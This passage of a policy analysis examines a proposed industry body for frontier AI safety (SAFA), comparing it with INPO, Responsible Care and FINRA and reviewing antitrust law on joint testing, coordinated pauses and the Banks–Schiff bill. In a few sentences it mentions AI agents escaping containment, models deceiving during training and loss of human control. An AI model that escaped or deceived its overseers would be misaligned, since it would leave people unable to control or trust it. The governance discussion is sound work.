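According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks: supporting outside testing of models before deployment, setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made, and certifying auditing firms and individual auditors. The third task may be the most useful, because a promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" means little until somebody states which capabilities, how thorough the tests must be, and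 what happens after a failure.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has enough resources and want tests beyond those it already runs. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he used to work for Anthropic.

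SAFA and CAISI could usefully check each other's results, but companies would need to know whose verdict counts. If SAFA passed a model and CAISI failed it, a developer in a hurry would be tempted to cite SAFA. One option is to give CAISI the tests that depend on classified government information, such as those for nuclear weapons risks, and leave the rest to SAFA or the auditors it certifies.

Membership is also unsettled. The companies do not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be included in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Stan notes that nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

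SAFA's relation to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is also unsettled, because SAFA's standards and incident rules would overlap with the FMF's work on standards and information sharing. SAFA's planners apparently want a body that has more power to act than the FMF and takes part more directly in testing. That could leave the FMF with its research grants and its confidential exchange of warnings. But then one industry body would ask a developer that has just had an accident for a private warning, and the other would ask for a formal report. The developer would need clear instructions about which comes first.

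One participant in the FMF's work was sceptical of the whole exercise and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another institution. The initiatives listed above make this hard to dismiss. SAFA would add something only if it did what the FMF can't, such as certifying auditors or punishing a member.

The list of candidates also suggests how small this field is. Those considered for the leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. METR evaluates both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Barnes would be advising a body that certifies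 her organisation and its competitors. Christiano would have ties to SAFA, to one of its founders and to the government agency that might check its work. Either could be an excellent adviser, but SAFA would need strict rules about which decisions they stay out of.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly see an industry body as the best available option. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, generally opposes regulation of technology but preferred the idea to direct government regulation of frontier AI. An industry body can pay engineers more than a government agency can, and can change a test in weeks when a new kind of model makes it obsolete.

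Opponents who think the risks are exaggerated see no need for SAFA. Huang has said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", and Zuckerberg thinks companies already have enough reason to be careful. Like SAFA's supporters, both men have money at stake, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown and Meta is trying to catch up with the three companies behind SAFA.

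Other critics accept the danger and think SAFA is too weak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told Hassabis's supporters that he understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that "self-regulation is not viable" because of conflicts of interest. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* takes a position between these two.

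In November 2026, a panel appointed by California's governor recommended that the state license auditors, consider assigning them to developers instead of letting developers choose, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous system. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes a METR employee, Rif Saurous, who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. SAFA's certificates would not remove that pressure if the companies still picked the auditor. SAFA could remove much of it by assigning auditors itself, which would not require a law if its members agreed to accept whomever it sent.

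Australia has announced a regulator that would enforce mandatory rules with "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, but the government has not yet published draft legislation or defined which models the rules would cover.

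### Would common standards shut out rivals?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not object to guardrails. He wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting."

The simplest version of this charge is that certification costs smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. Suppose that certifying a model costs $20 million in staff, paperwork and tests. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion, but 10% for a company with $200 million. The larger company could profit from the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety. Axios makes a similar point about lawyers and security teams, which the leading companies already employ and a startup would have to hire.

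However, anyone who trains a frontier model has already spent a great deal on computing power, so a $20 million certificate would stop few of the developers the rules are meant for. The cost would do more harm if developers of smaller models also came to need the certificate, for instance because banks and government departments began to ask every supplier for one. SAFA could reduce this harm by charging according to revenue, as the SEMATECH consortium did with its chip makers.

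SAFA would also face the subtler problem of deciding which models count as frontier models. Hassabis wants to update the benchmarks regularly as models improve. Suppose the threshold starts at the level of today's best models and the other developers are nine months behind. If SAFA never moves it, the rules will cover those developers in nine months and many small ones later. If SAFA keeps raising it, the other developers may never reach it, and a model that can help someone design a pathogen would then escape testing merely because better models exist. For the gravest dangers, a fixed threshold is safer. It need not burden latecomers much, because the tests will already exist when they reach the threshold, and SAFA could share them for free.

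The wording of a standard can also exclude a rival without naming it. A company that lets people download its model can't monitor their conversations with it, so a rule that requires monitoring would ban every open model, dangerous or not. SAFA could instead limit how much help an attacker can get from a model and let developers choose how to stay under that limit. Open models might still fail more often, since attackers can strip out their safeguards, but the rule would then be excluding them because of a real difference in risk.

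Early testing creates a different worry for small developers. Under Hassabis's plan, they would give unreleased models to a body that their largest competitors fund. Cohere would reasonably want to know who on SAFA's staff could see its model, where those people had worked before and whether they could return.

Under current plans, SAFA's standards would at first apply mainly to the companies writing them, so the charge that it is shutting out rivals is premature. Gomez's complaint about who writes the standards is stronger, because developers now outside the working group could have to follow them later. The behaviour of his company, Cohere, also fits what he wrote. In November, Cohere and the French developer Mistral joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", whose signatories promise to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut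 down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A promise with no clear enforcement is easy to make, but Cohere was at least willing to make it alongside companies it had called a cartel.

The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission also warned of "moat digging" when commenting on the request for an antitrust exemption described in Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Whether or not that is the intention, SAFA could reduce much of the suspicion by publishing its draft standards, replying to objections in public and giving outside developers the board seats Hassabis proposed for them.

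### How nuclear operators learned to inspect one another

The best evidence that competitors can police themselves comes from American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that ran a commercial reactor joined.

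The title of Joseph Rees's classic account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the members' motive. After Three Mile Island, they believed that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Careful operators therefore had a strong interest in what careless ones were doing.

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes people on loan from other operators, who know from their own work what good practice looks like and where a plant's staff might hide a problem. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The operator's chief executive hears the grade privately, but at an annual meeting the chief executives also learn how their plants compare, which is uncomfortable for most of those with bad grades.

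Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurance company requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Finally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can fine an operator or close its plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of which of these pressures mattered. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning assessment of Philadelphia Electric's management, and the company's most senior executives soon left. The industry's disapproval became effective only after the regulator had closed the plant and the company needed to convince people that it had changed.

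American reactors became much more reliable, going from less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers also have no non-members to compare with members.

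INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had been developing for years without INPO's visitors or the NRC's inspectors catching it.

Frontier AI developers, like utilities in 1979, have a stake in one another's accidents. But those utilities mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer could explain a better maintenance routine to another utility without losing customers to it. AI developers compete for customers, and an Anthropic engineer on loan to inspect OpenAI might learn something worth a great deal of money.

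An arrangement like INPO's can survive competition. Many American reactors later passed to companies that sell power in competitive markets, and INPO continued to operate. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse at those plants and by some measures improved. But electricity is the same whichever reactor produces it, so nuclear operators don't win customers with trade secrets the way AI developers can. SAFA would therefore do better to copy INPO's visits and grades but use inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

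### What happened when nobody punished chemical companies

Responsible Care also began after a disaster. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies drew up a code of conduct the following year, and the American industry's trade association adopted its own version in the late 1980s. Members had to follow principles and detailed codes on matters such as preventing pollution, transporting chemicals and talking to people who lived near their plants.

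At first, companies assessed their own compliance. The association could expel a member but had not done so when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the government's public inventory of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

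An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose membership is worth $10 million to a company with a bad reputation and $2 million to one that people already trust. Cleaning up properly would cost the first company $8 million and the second $1 million, while pretending to clean up would cost either $500,000. If nobody checks, the company with the bad reputation does best by joining and pretending, for a gain of $9.5 million. If the association reliably expels pretenders, that company can gain from joining only by really cleaning up, which leaves it $2 million better off.

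King and Lenox could not run an experiment, so other differences between members and non-members may explain part of the gap. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result with a different method in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They allowed for the possibility that different kinds of company choose to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

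In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds. An effect that large deserves some caution, but it makes sense that the program would affect accidents differently from pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its own workers and attracts news coverage. Ordinary emissions cause harm slowly, mostly to people outside the company, and few of them know who is responsible.

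SAFA might therefore handle some dangers better than others, even without sanctions. Developers want to stop agents from escaping, because an escaped agent can damage their own systems and bring in the police. They have less reason to spend money on a danger that builds up gradually among people who never use their products. A containment standard could rely largely on members' self-interest, but someone would need to enforce a standard on gradual harms.

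Lenox and Jennifer Nash studied four such programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003) and concluded that a credible threat of expulsion helps keep out companies that only want the reputation that membership brings. The chemical association did not require certification by outside auditors until its programme was well over a decade old.

### Where FINRA gets its powers

SAFA's stated model, FINRA, has the means of enforcement that Responsible Care lacked. In 1938, Congress allowed associations of stockbrokers to regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Almost every firm that buys and sells securities for the public must belong. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members, and an expelled firm generally can't carry on the business.

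The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court went further and held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. When a private body uses powers from Congress to take away someone's livelihood, a public official needs to take responsibility for the decision.

As a purely private association, SAFA could expel a member more freely, but the former member could keep selling its models. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority concerns the securities business, so the president probably could not give an AI body FINRA's powers just by placing it under the SEC.

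Even with this legal support, FINRA has many critics. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of serving the brokerage firms that fund it more than the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay an occasional fine than spend the money to follow the rules. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label.

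Low fines would be an even bigger problem in AI. If a developer earns an extra $500 million by releasing a model a month early and has a 50% chance of being caught, a fine has to exceed $1 billion to make waiting more profitable. Few private associations could collect that from a founding member. The power to delay a release would be far more useful than the power to fine, because it would take away the month the developer was trying to gain.

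FINRA also has thousands of members and doesn't depend on any one of them. If SAFA's three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would cost SAFA a third of its income and leave it with no leverage over one of the world's most capable developers. SAFA could reduce the financial damage by collecting several years' dues in advance, but it would still lack leverage unless customers or governments treated expulsion as a reason to stop using the company's models.

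FINRA lets anyone look up a broker's disciplinary record on its website, and this part of its system would be easy to copy. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used those records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). They found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The results reflect poorly on FINRA, but outsiders could obtain them only because FINRA publishes the data.

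### What SAFA would need from outside

The table compares the three older arrangements with what the companies have planned for SAFA.

| | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | In practice, through the industry's insurer | Only for members of the trade association | Yes, by law for nearly all brokers who serve the public | Undecided; no law requires it |
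| Sanctions | Bad grades, higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives | Expulsion, unused in the early years | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Outside overseer | NRC, which can close a plant | None for the programme itself | SEC, which reviews rules and penalties | None at launch |
| Publication | Plants' grades stay private | At first, little about individual companies | Public disciplinary records | Undecided |

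INPO and FINRA differ in almost every row, but in both cases a public agency can impose a penalty that the industry cannot cancel. Responsible Care had no such agency behind its codes, and it did badly on pollution. Three programmes are too few to establish a rule, particularly since brokers, reactors and chemical plants have little else in common, but they suggest that the companies dropped the most important part of Hassabis's plan when they decided to go ahead without government oversight.

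They may get an overseer anyway. If Australia requires frontier developers to meet its standards, its regulator will need detailed tests. SAFA could write some of them and leave the regulator to decide who passes. California could likewise make a SAFA certificate one condition for an auditor's licence while keeping the right to revoke the licence. SAFA could then work without large powers of its own, provided its standards were precise enough for a regulator to apply, and it could start writing those standards at once.

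Insurers might put some pressure on developers even sooner. The nuclear insurer made INPO membership practically unavoidable without any new law. An insurer that covers banks or hospitals against AI accidents could charge them more for using a model whose developer had refused an inspection. But the nuclear operators jointly owned their insurer and all needed its cover, while the largest AI developers may be rich enough to do without insurance. A commercial insurer would also need to see the inspectors' findings to set a sensible premium.

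Secrecy is harder to defend for SAFA than for INPO. The NRC has its own inspectors at every plant and can see INPO's reports, so a bad grade doesn't stay entirely inside the industry. Until SAFA has a comparable overseer, it should publish the name of each model it assesses, which standards the model met, and whether the developer released it despite any it failed. It can withhold details that would help an attacker. The list would also let researchers repeat King and Lenox's comparison and find out whether SAFA members have fewer accidents than other developers.

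SAFA might delay the laws it needs. The White House has already used the lack of agreement among the companies as a reason to wait, and officials could use a new industry body as a reason to wait longer. Hassabis's plan makes testing mandatory once the tests are "effective and robust" but doesn't say who decides when they are. If the members decide, they could keep asking for more trials. The founders could address this by having SAFA's charter require independent experts to report publicly, on a fixed date, on whether the tests work and whether any member has ignored a failed one.

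## What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what competitors may agree on. A standards body founded by three rivals is an agreement between competitors, and so is almost everything else a shared body does. AI companies, their lawyers and the officials who enforce the law disagree about how much joint safety work it allows.

### How American courts judge agreements

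Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, fall under the per se rule, which makes them illegal whatever their purpose or effect.

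Both tests apply only to agreements. Anthropic acted alone when it delayed its next model in November 2026, so Section 1 was not an obstacle, even if the company hoped its rivals would follow.

The penalties help explain why company lawyers are cautious. The Justice Department can prosecute cartels as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. Customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses plus legal fees.

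A good safety reason does not make an agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to discuss prices with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a profession could not overrule that decision. The case is a problem for AI developers, whose main argument for slowing down together is that competition makes them cut corners.

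AI developers might do better to argue that customers can't tell how safe a model is. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court accepted that limits on dentists' advertising might help competition because patients find it hard to compare dentists, and it required a fuller analysis before the limits could be ruled illegal. A common safety test could similarly help customers compare AI models, though it is harder to see how a joint pause in development would.

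### From joint tests to divided markets

The table ranks the main activities of a shared body roughly from the least to the most legal risk.

| Activity | Likely test | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research and testing | Rule of reason | Members give up their own research or shut rivals out |
| Standards | Rule of reason | Members write a standard to exclude a competitor |
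| Warnings about attacks, flaws and accidents | Rule of reason | Members also learn one another's prices, costs or release plans |
| Joint pause | Disputed | The pause is long, broad or unrelated to a specific danger |
| Division of markets | Per se | Already illegal |

Joint research and testing rarely cause legal trouble if members stay free to do their own work. Felstead thinks the law is less certain when companies give each other access to unreleased models and private research. He suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in 2025, though they also had practical reasons to keep the exercise simple.

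Companies left out of a joint project may also have a complaint. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of organisations exclusive access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview, so they could look for security flaws in important infrastructure. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in ProMarket argued that this arrangement could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The organisers of a shared project can reduce this risk by admitting anyone who meets published criteria.

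Standards bodies can be liable for what their volunteers do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of a leading maker of boiler safety devices sat on a subcommittee that interpreted the society's safety code. He helped arrange an official letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the letter. If SAFA borrowed staff from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, it would run the same risk whenever they judged another developer's model.

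Warnings are safest when they stay technical. A developer can tell its rivals that a test environment has a flaw without revealing any business plans. If it adds that its next model has failed a biology test and will not be released before March, its rivals also learn that they have until at least then before they face the new product. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) already forbids members from using shared information to make their products more competitive. It could also keep release dates out of warnings unless another company needs the date to protect itself.

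Companies may divide work within a joint project but not the market for their products. Two developers could agree that one will build a biology test and the other a hacking test for both to use. They could not agree that one will sell only to hospitals and the other only to banks, even if both believed that specialising would make their models safer.

A single body for all these activities would bring legally safe and legally risky subjects into the same meetings. The European carmakers' technical talks on diesel exhaust show how easily engineers can move from one to the other. Antitrust lawyers would therefore probably prefer any discussion of the pace of AI development to be held separately, with different people.

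### When a pause becomes an agreement

Felstead's 2025 paper identifies four antitrust concerns for developers that cooperate: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and sharing sensitive information. A coordinated pause most directly raises the concern about output. Felstead writes in his 2026 article that such a pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as restricting output, a classic violation of the Sherman Act.

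Felstead's analysis of OpenAI's Charter draws the legal line between a company's own decision and an agreement with a rival. A promise only to stop competing with a rival close to building AGI could be OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI also promises to assist the rival and to work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". The rival would have to consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement to limit output. Felstead adds that the promise is so vague that OpenAI may never carry it out, but that it could still raise antitrust issues, depending on the facts.

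The same distinction applies to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett propose. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause and faces only public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk grows if executives negotiate through announcements. A chief executive who says publicly that his company will pause if the others do is inviting an agreement, and a court might treat matching replies as evidence that the others accepted.

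Developers who promise one another in advance to pause plainly have an agreement. A court might apply the per se rule because they have agreed to produce less. The developers would answer that courts reserve this rule for practices they know well, and that a pause triggered by a dangerous test result is new. Their argument would be stronger if the pause covered only models with the dangerous capability and ended on a fixed date unless somebody showed that the danger remained. Even under the rule of reason, they would have to show a benefit for competition, and the engineers' case limits the arguments they could make.

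Hiring a common auditor may not avoid the problem. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court inferred that they had agreed with one another. A court could reach the same conclusion if several developers sign matching contracts with an auditor, each knowing that the rest have promised to pause. It would be legally safer for the auditor to report a dangerous result and let each developer decide what to do, but then no developer could count on the others to pause.

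The remaining version, in which a law requires the tests and the pause, is the safest. Companies that obey a valid federal law have not made a private agreement, and American courts generally let competitors lobby together for such a law. A state would have to be more careful. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a state board run by practising dentists needed active state supervision to be immune from federal antitrust law. If California let SAFA decide when developers must pause, state officials would need to review those decisions.

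### Protections that already exist

The main protection for joint research is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the current version of the 1984 law that helped SEMATECH. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint ventures that qualify. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only their actual losses, instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks that carefully drafted safety projects could qualify, because the law covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

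In the earlier example of a test for attacks on power grids, six developers saved about $4 million each by sharing the design. Suppose one company's lawyers estimate a 2% chance that sharing will make it liable for $100 million of harm. The expected cost is $6 million with triple damages but $2 million with single damages, so the company does better to build its own test under the first rule and to share under the second.

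The Act does not protect an agreement to pause, since, as Felstead points out, it excludes agreements to restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that stop members from doing other research, unless the restriction protects the venture's own secrets or results. He suggests that Congress could amend the Act to allow output limits tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

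Congress added a separate protection for standards bodies in 2004. It covers the organisation but not the companies that take part, and to qualify, the organisation must have open and balanced procedures, including a right of appeal. SAFA would have trouble qualifying if its three founders made all the decisions. Giving outsiders board seats, as Hassabis proposed, would therefore help it legally as well as politically.

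Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge a specific proposal. The Department can speed up these reviews. During the pandemic in 2020, it aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days, and it told six drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to exchange information on manufacturing capacity for antibody treatments. A favourable review does not stop customers, competitors or states from suing, and the Department can change its mind.

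The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further. Companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyberattack, or ways to defend against one, for cybersecurity purposes. A stolen password or a new method of breaking into a laboratory's servers would clearly qualify. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act also covers other safety research, but he recommends an explicit exemption. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen, for example, has little to do with a cyberattack.

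This exemption's future is also uncertain, because Congress has extended it only temporarily. MeriTalk reported that it was due to expire on 30 January 2026, after lawmakers left a longer renewal out of the annual defence bill. Congress has probably extended it again since then, because Felstead described it as current law in March and two senators said in July that existing laws let companies share information about cyber threats. A permanent exchange of warnings needs a legal basis that doesn't depend on repeated extensions.

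If the exemption lapsed, companies could still point to a 2014 policy statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that this reassurance may not cover coordination on the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing.

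### The old safety zone for research

From 2000 to December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which described arrangements the two agencies would normally not challenge. One of these "safety zones" covered joint research. It applied if at least three other independent research efforts had the specialised assets and the incentive to do closely comparable work. The agencies judged comparability by factors including the efforts' size, timing, funding and skilled staff.

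The table applies this test to three possible alliances that develop methods needing access to the inner workings of a frontier model.

| Alliance | Clearest outside efforts | Where the rest would have to come from | Inside the zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Meta, xAI | One from Microsoft, Amazon or a Chinese developer | Probably |
| The FMF's six members | xAI | Two from Chinese or smaller Western developers | Doubtful |
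| The FMF's members and xAI | None | Three from Chinese or smaller Western developers | Probably not |

Even the smallest alliance is an uncertain case. AI Central reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, so officials might not have counted Microsoft or Amazon as fully independent of the alliance. They might also have decided that a developer several months behind was not doing comparable work.

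The answer would differ for work that doesn't require a developer's cooperation. SecureBio, for example, built a virology test, and many universities and nonprofits could build others. An alliance of all seven companies might therefore have been inside the zone for a test of released models, but outside it for a method of detecting deception during training.

An exchange of safety warnings works best when every developer joins, but under the rule each new member of a joint research project left one fewer outside effort to count. A project outside the zone could still be legal. Its members lacked only the agencies' assurance, which had never bound the courts or private plaintiffs. The zone also did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, so it would have given little protection to an agreement to pause.

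The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026, the agencies asked the public for ideas on a replacement, and the comment period closed in May. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, proposed protecting joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market.

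New guidelines had apparently not appeared by mid-November. After the September arguments, Mondaq still said the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies.

### The rules in Europe

A shared body whose members sell models in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, but allows those that meet four conditions. They must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place.

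Safety fits into this test more easily than into the American one, because a safer model is a form of technical progress. The chapter on environmental cooperation in the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors also lets companies count some benefits to society at large, provided that the customers who pay for the benefit substantially overlap with the people who receive it. AI developers could argue that their customers, like everyone else, would benefit from fewer engineered pathogens. They would still have to show that a milder restriction on competition could not achieve this.

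Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts joint research. Competitors qualify if together they have no more than 25% of the relevant market. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that cooperation is most likely to promote progress if the partners contribute "complementary skills, assets or activities". A partnership between a frontier AI company and a group of virologists fits that description better than one between two developers with similar models.

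The leading developers' combined share of any market for frontier models would probably exceed the European exemption's 25% limit. They could still do joint research, but they would have to show that it met the conditions of Article 101. If the American agencies adopted the proposed 25% limit, it would do little to help them. The European exemption also excludes agreements to limit output, so an agreement to pause would not qualify, whatever the companies' market share.

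*AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, found that some proposals for cooperation in AI could conflict with European competition law, but that companies could reduce the conflict through careful design. According to Fladgate, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2026 that she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support efforts to "pace the frontier". Such an invitation doesn't exempt the developers from Article 101.

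### The request for a waiver

Accounts differ on what Amodei wanted when he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that month. Fladgate describes it as permission to coordinate on safety standards, while Miller describes it as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Developers can probably agree on many standards without a waiver, but they would need one much more to limit the pace of development. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

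OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, he cited airlines as a precedent for companies helping one another with safety. Amodei and Lehane may both be right if Lehane meant tests and standards. Airlines share information about accidents, but they can't agree to cancel flights and leave passengers with fewer seats.

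Ferguson said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He objected that the companies were also asking for new regulation, which could create barriers for challengers while the exemption protected incumbents. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies had similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The objection is weaker if the companies want only to warn one another about attacks than if they also want to decide when newcomers may release a model.

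Other enforcers argued an exemption was unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Evan Miller, a lawyer in private practice, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

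An offer of a meeting is of limited use because it commits nobody. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the division. A new head could take a different view. The update also reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress. Such suits can go ahead even if the government has no objection to the companies' conduct.

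In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and favour structured safety talks between the companies until Washington provides real leadership. Such talks would be enough for many standards and warnings, particularly if government lawyers attended and the companies published their agenda in advance. But if the companies agreed in these talks to slow down, they would still need legal protection.

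Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants an antitrust defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. But Congress designed the law mainly to increase supply, so it would be an awkward basis for an agreement to release fewer AI models.

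### What the Banks–Schiff bill would permit

On 23 July 2026, before Amodei published his essay, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill to create an exemption. NDTV Profit described it as a narrow measure that would let AI companies share information. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes much further. It would exempt two kinds of cooperation:

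- exchanging information or assistance about certain AI security risks
- agreeing to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI in order to reduce those risks

The risks the bill covers include theft by hostile countries' companies, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control. It also covers AI that improves itself in ways that make any of these more likely, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. The bill would therefore legalise something close to the joint pause that existing law makes risky. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) lists shared warnings and coordinated responses but does not mention agreements to delay a model.

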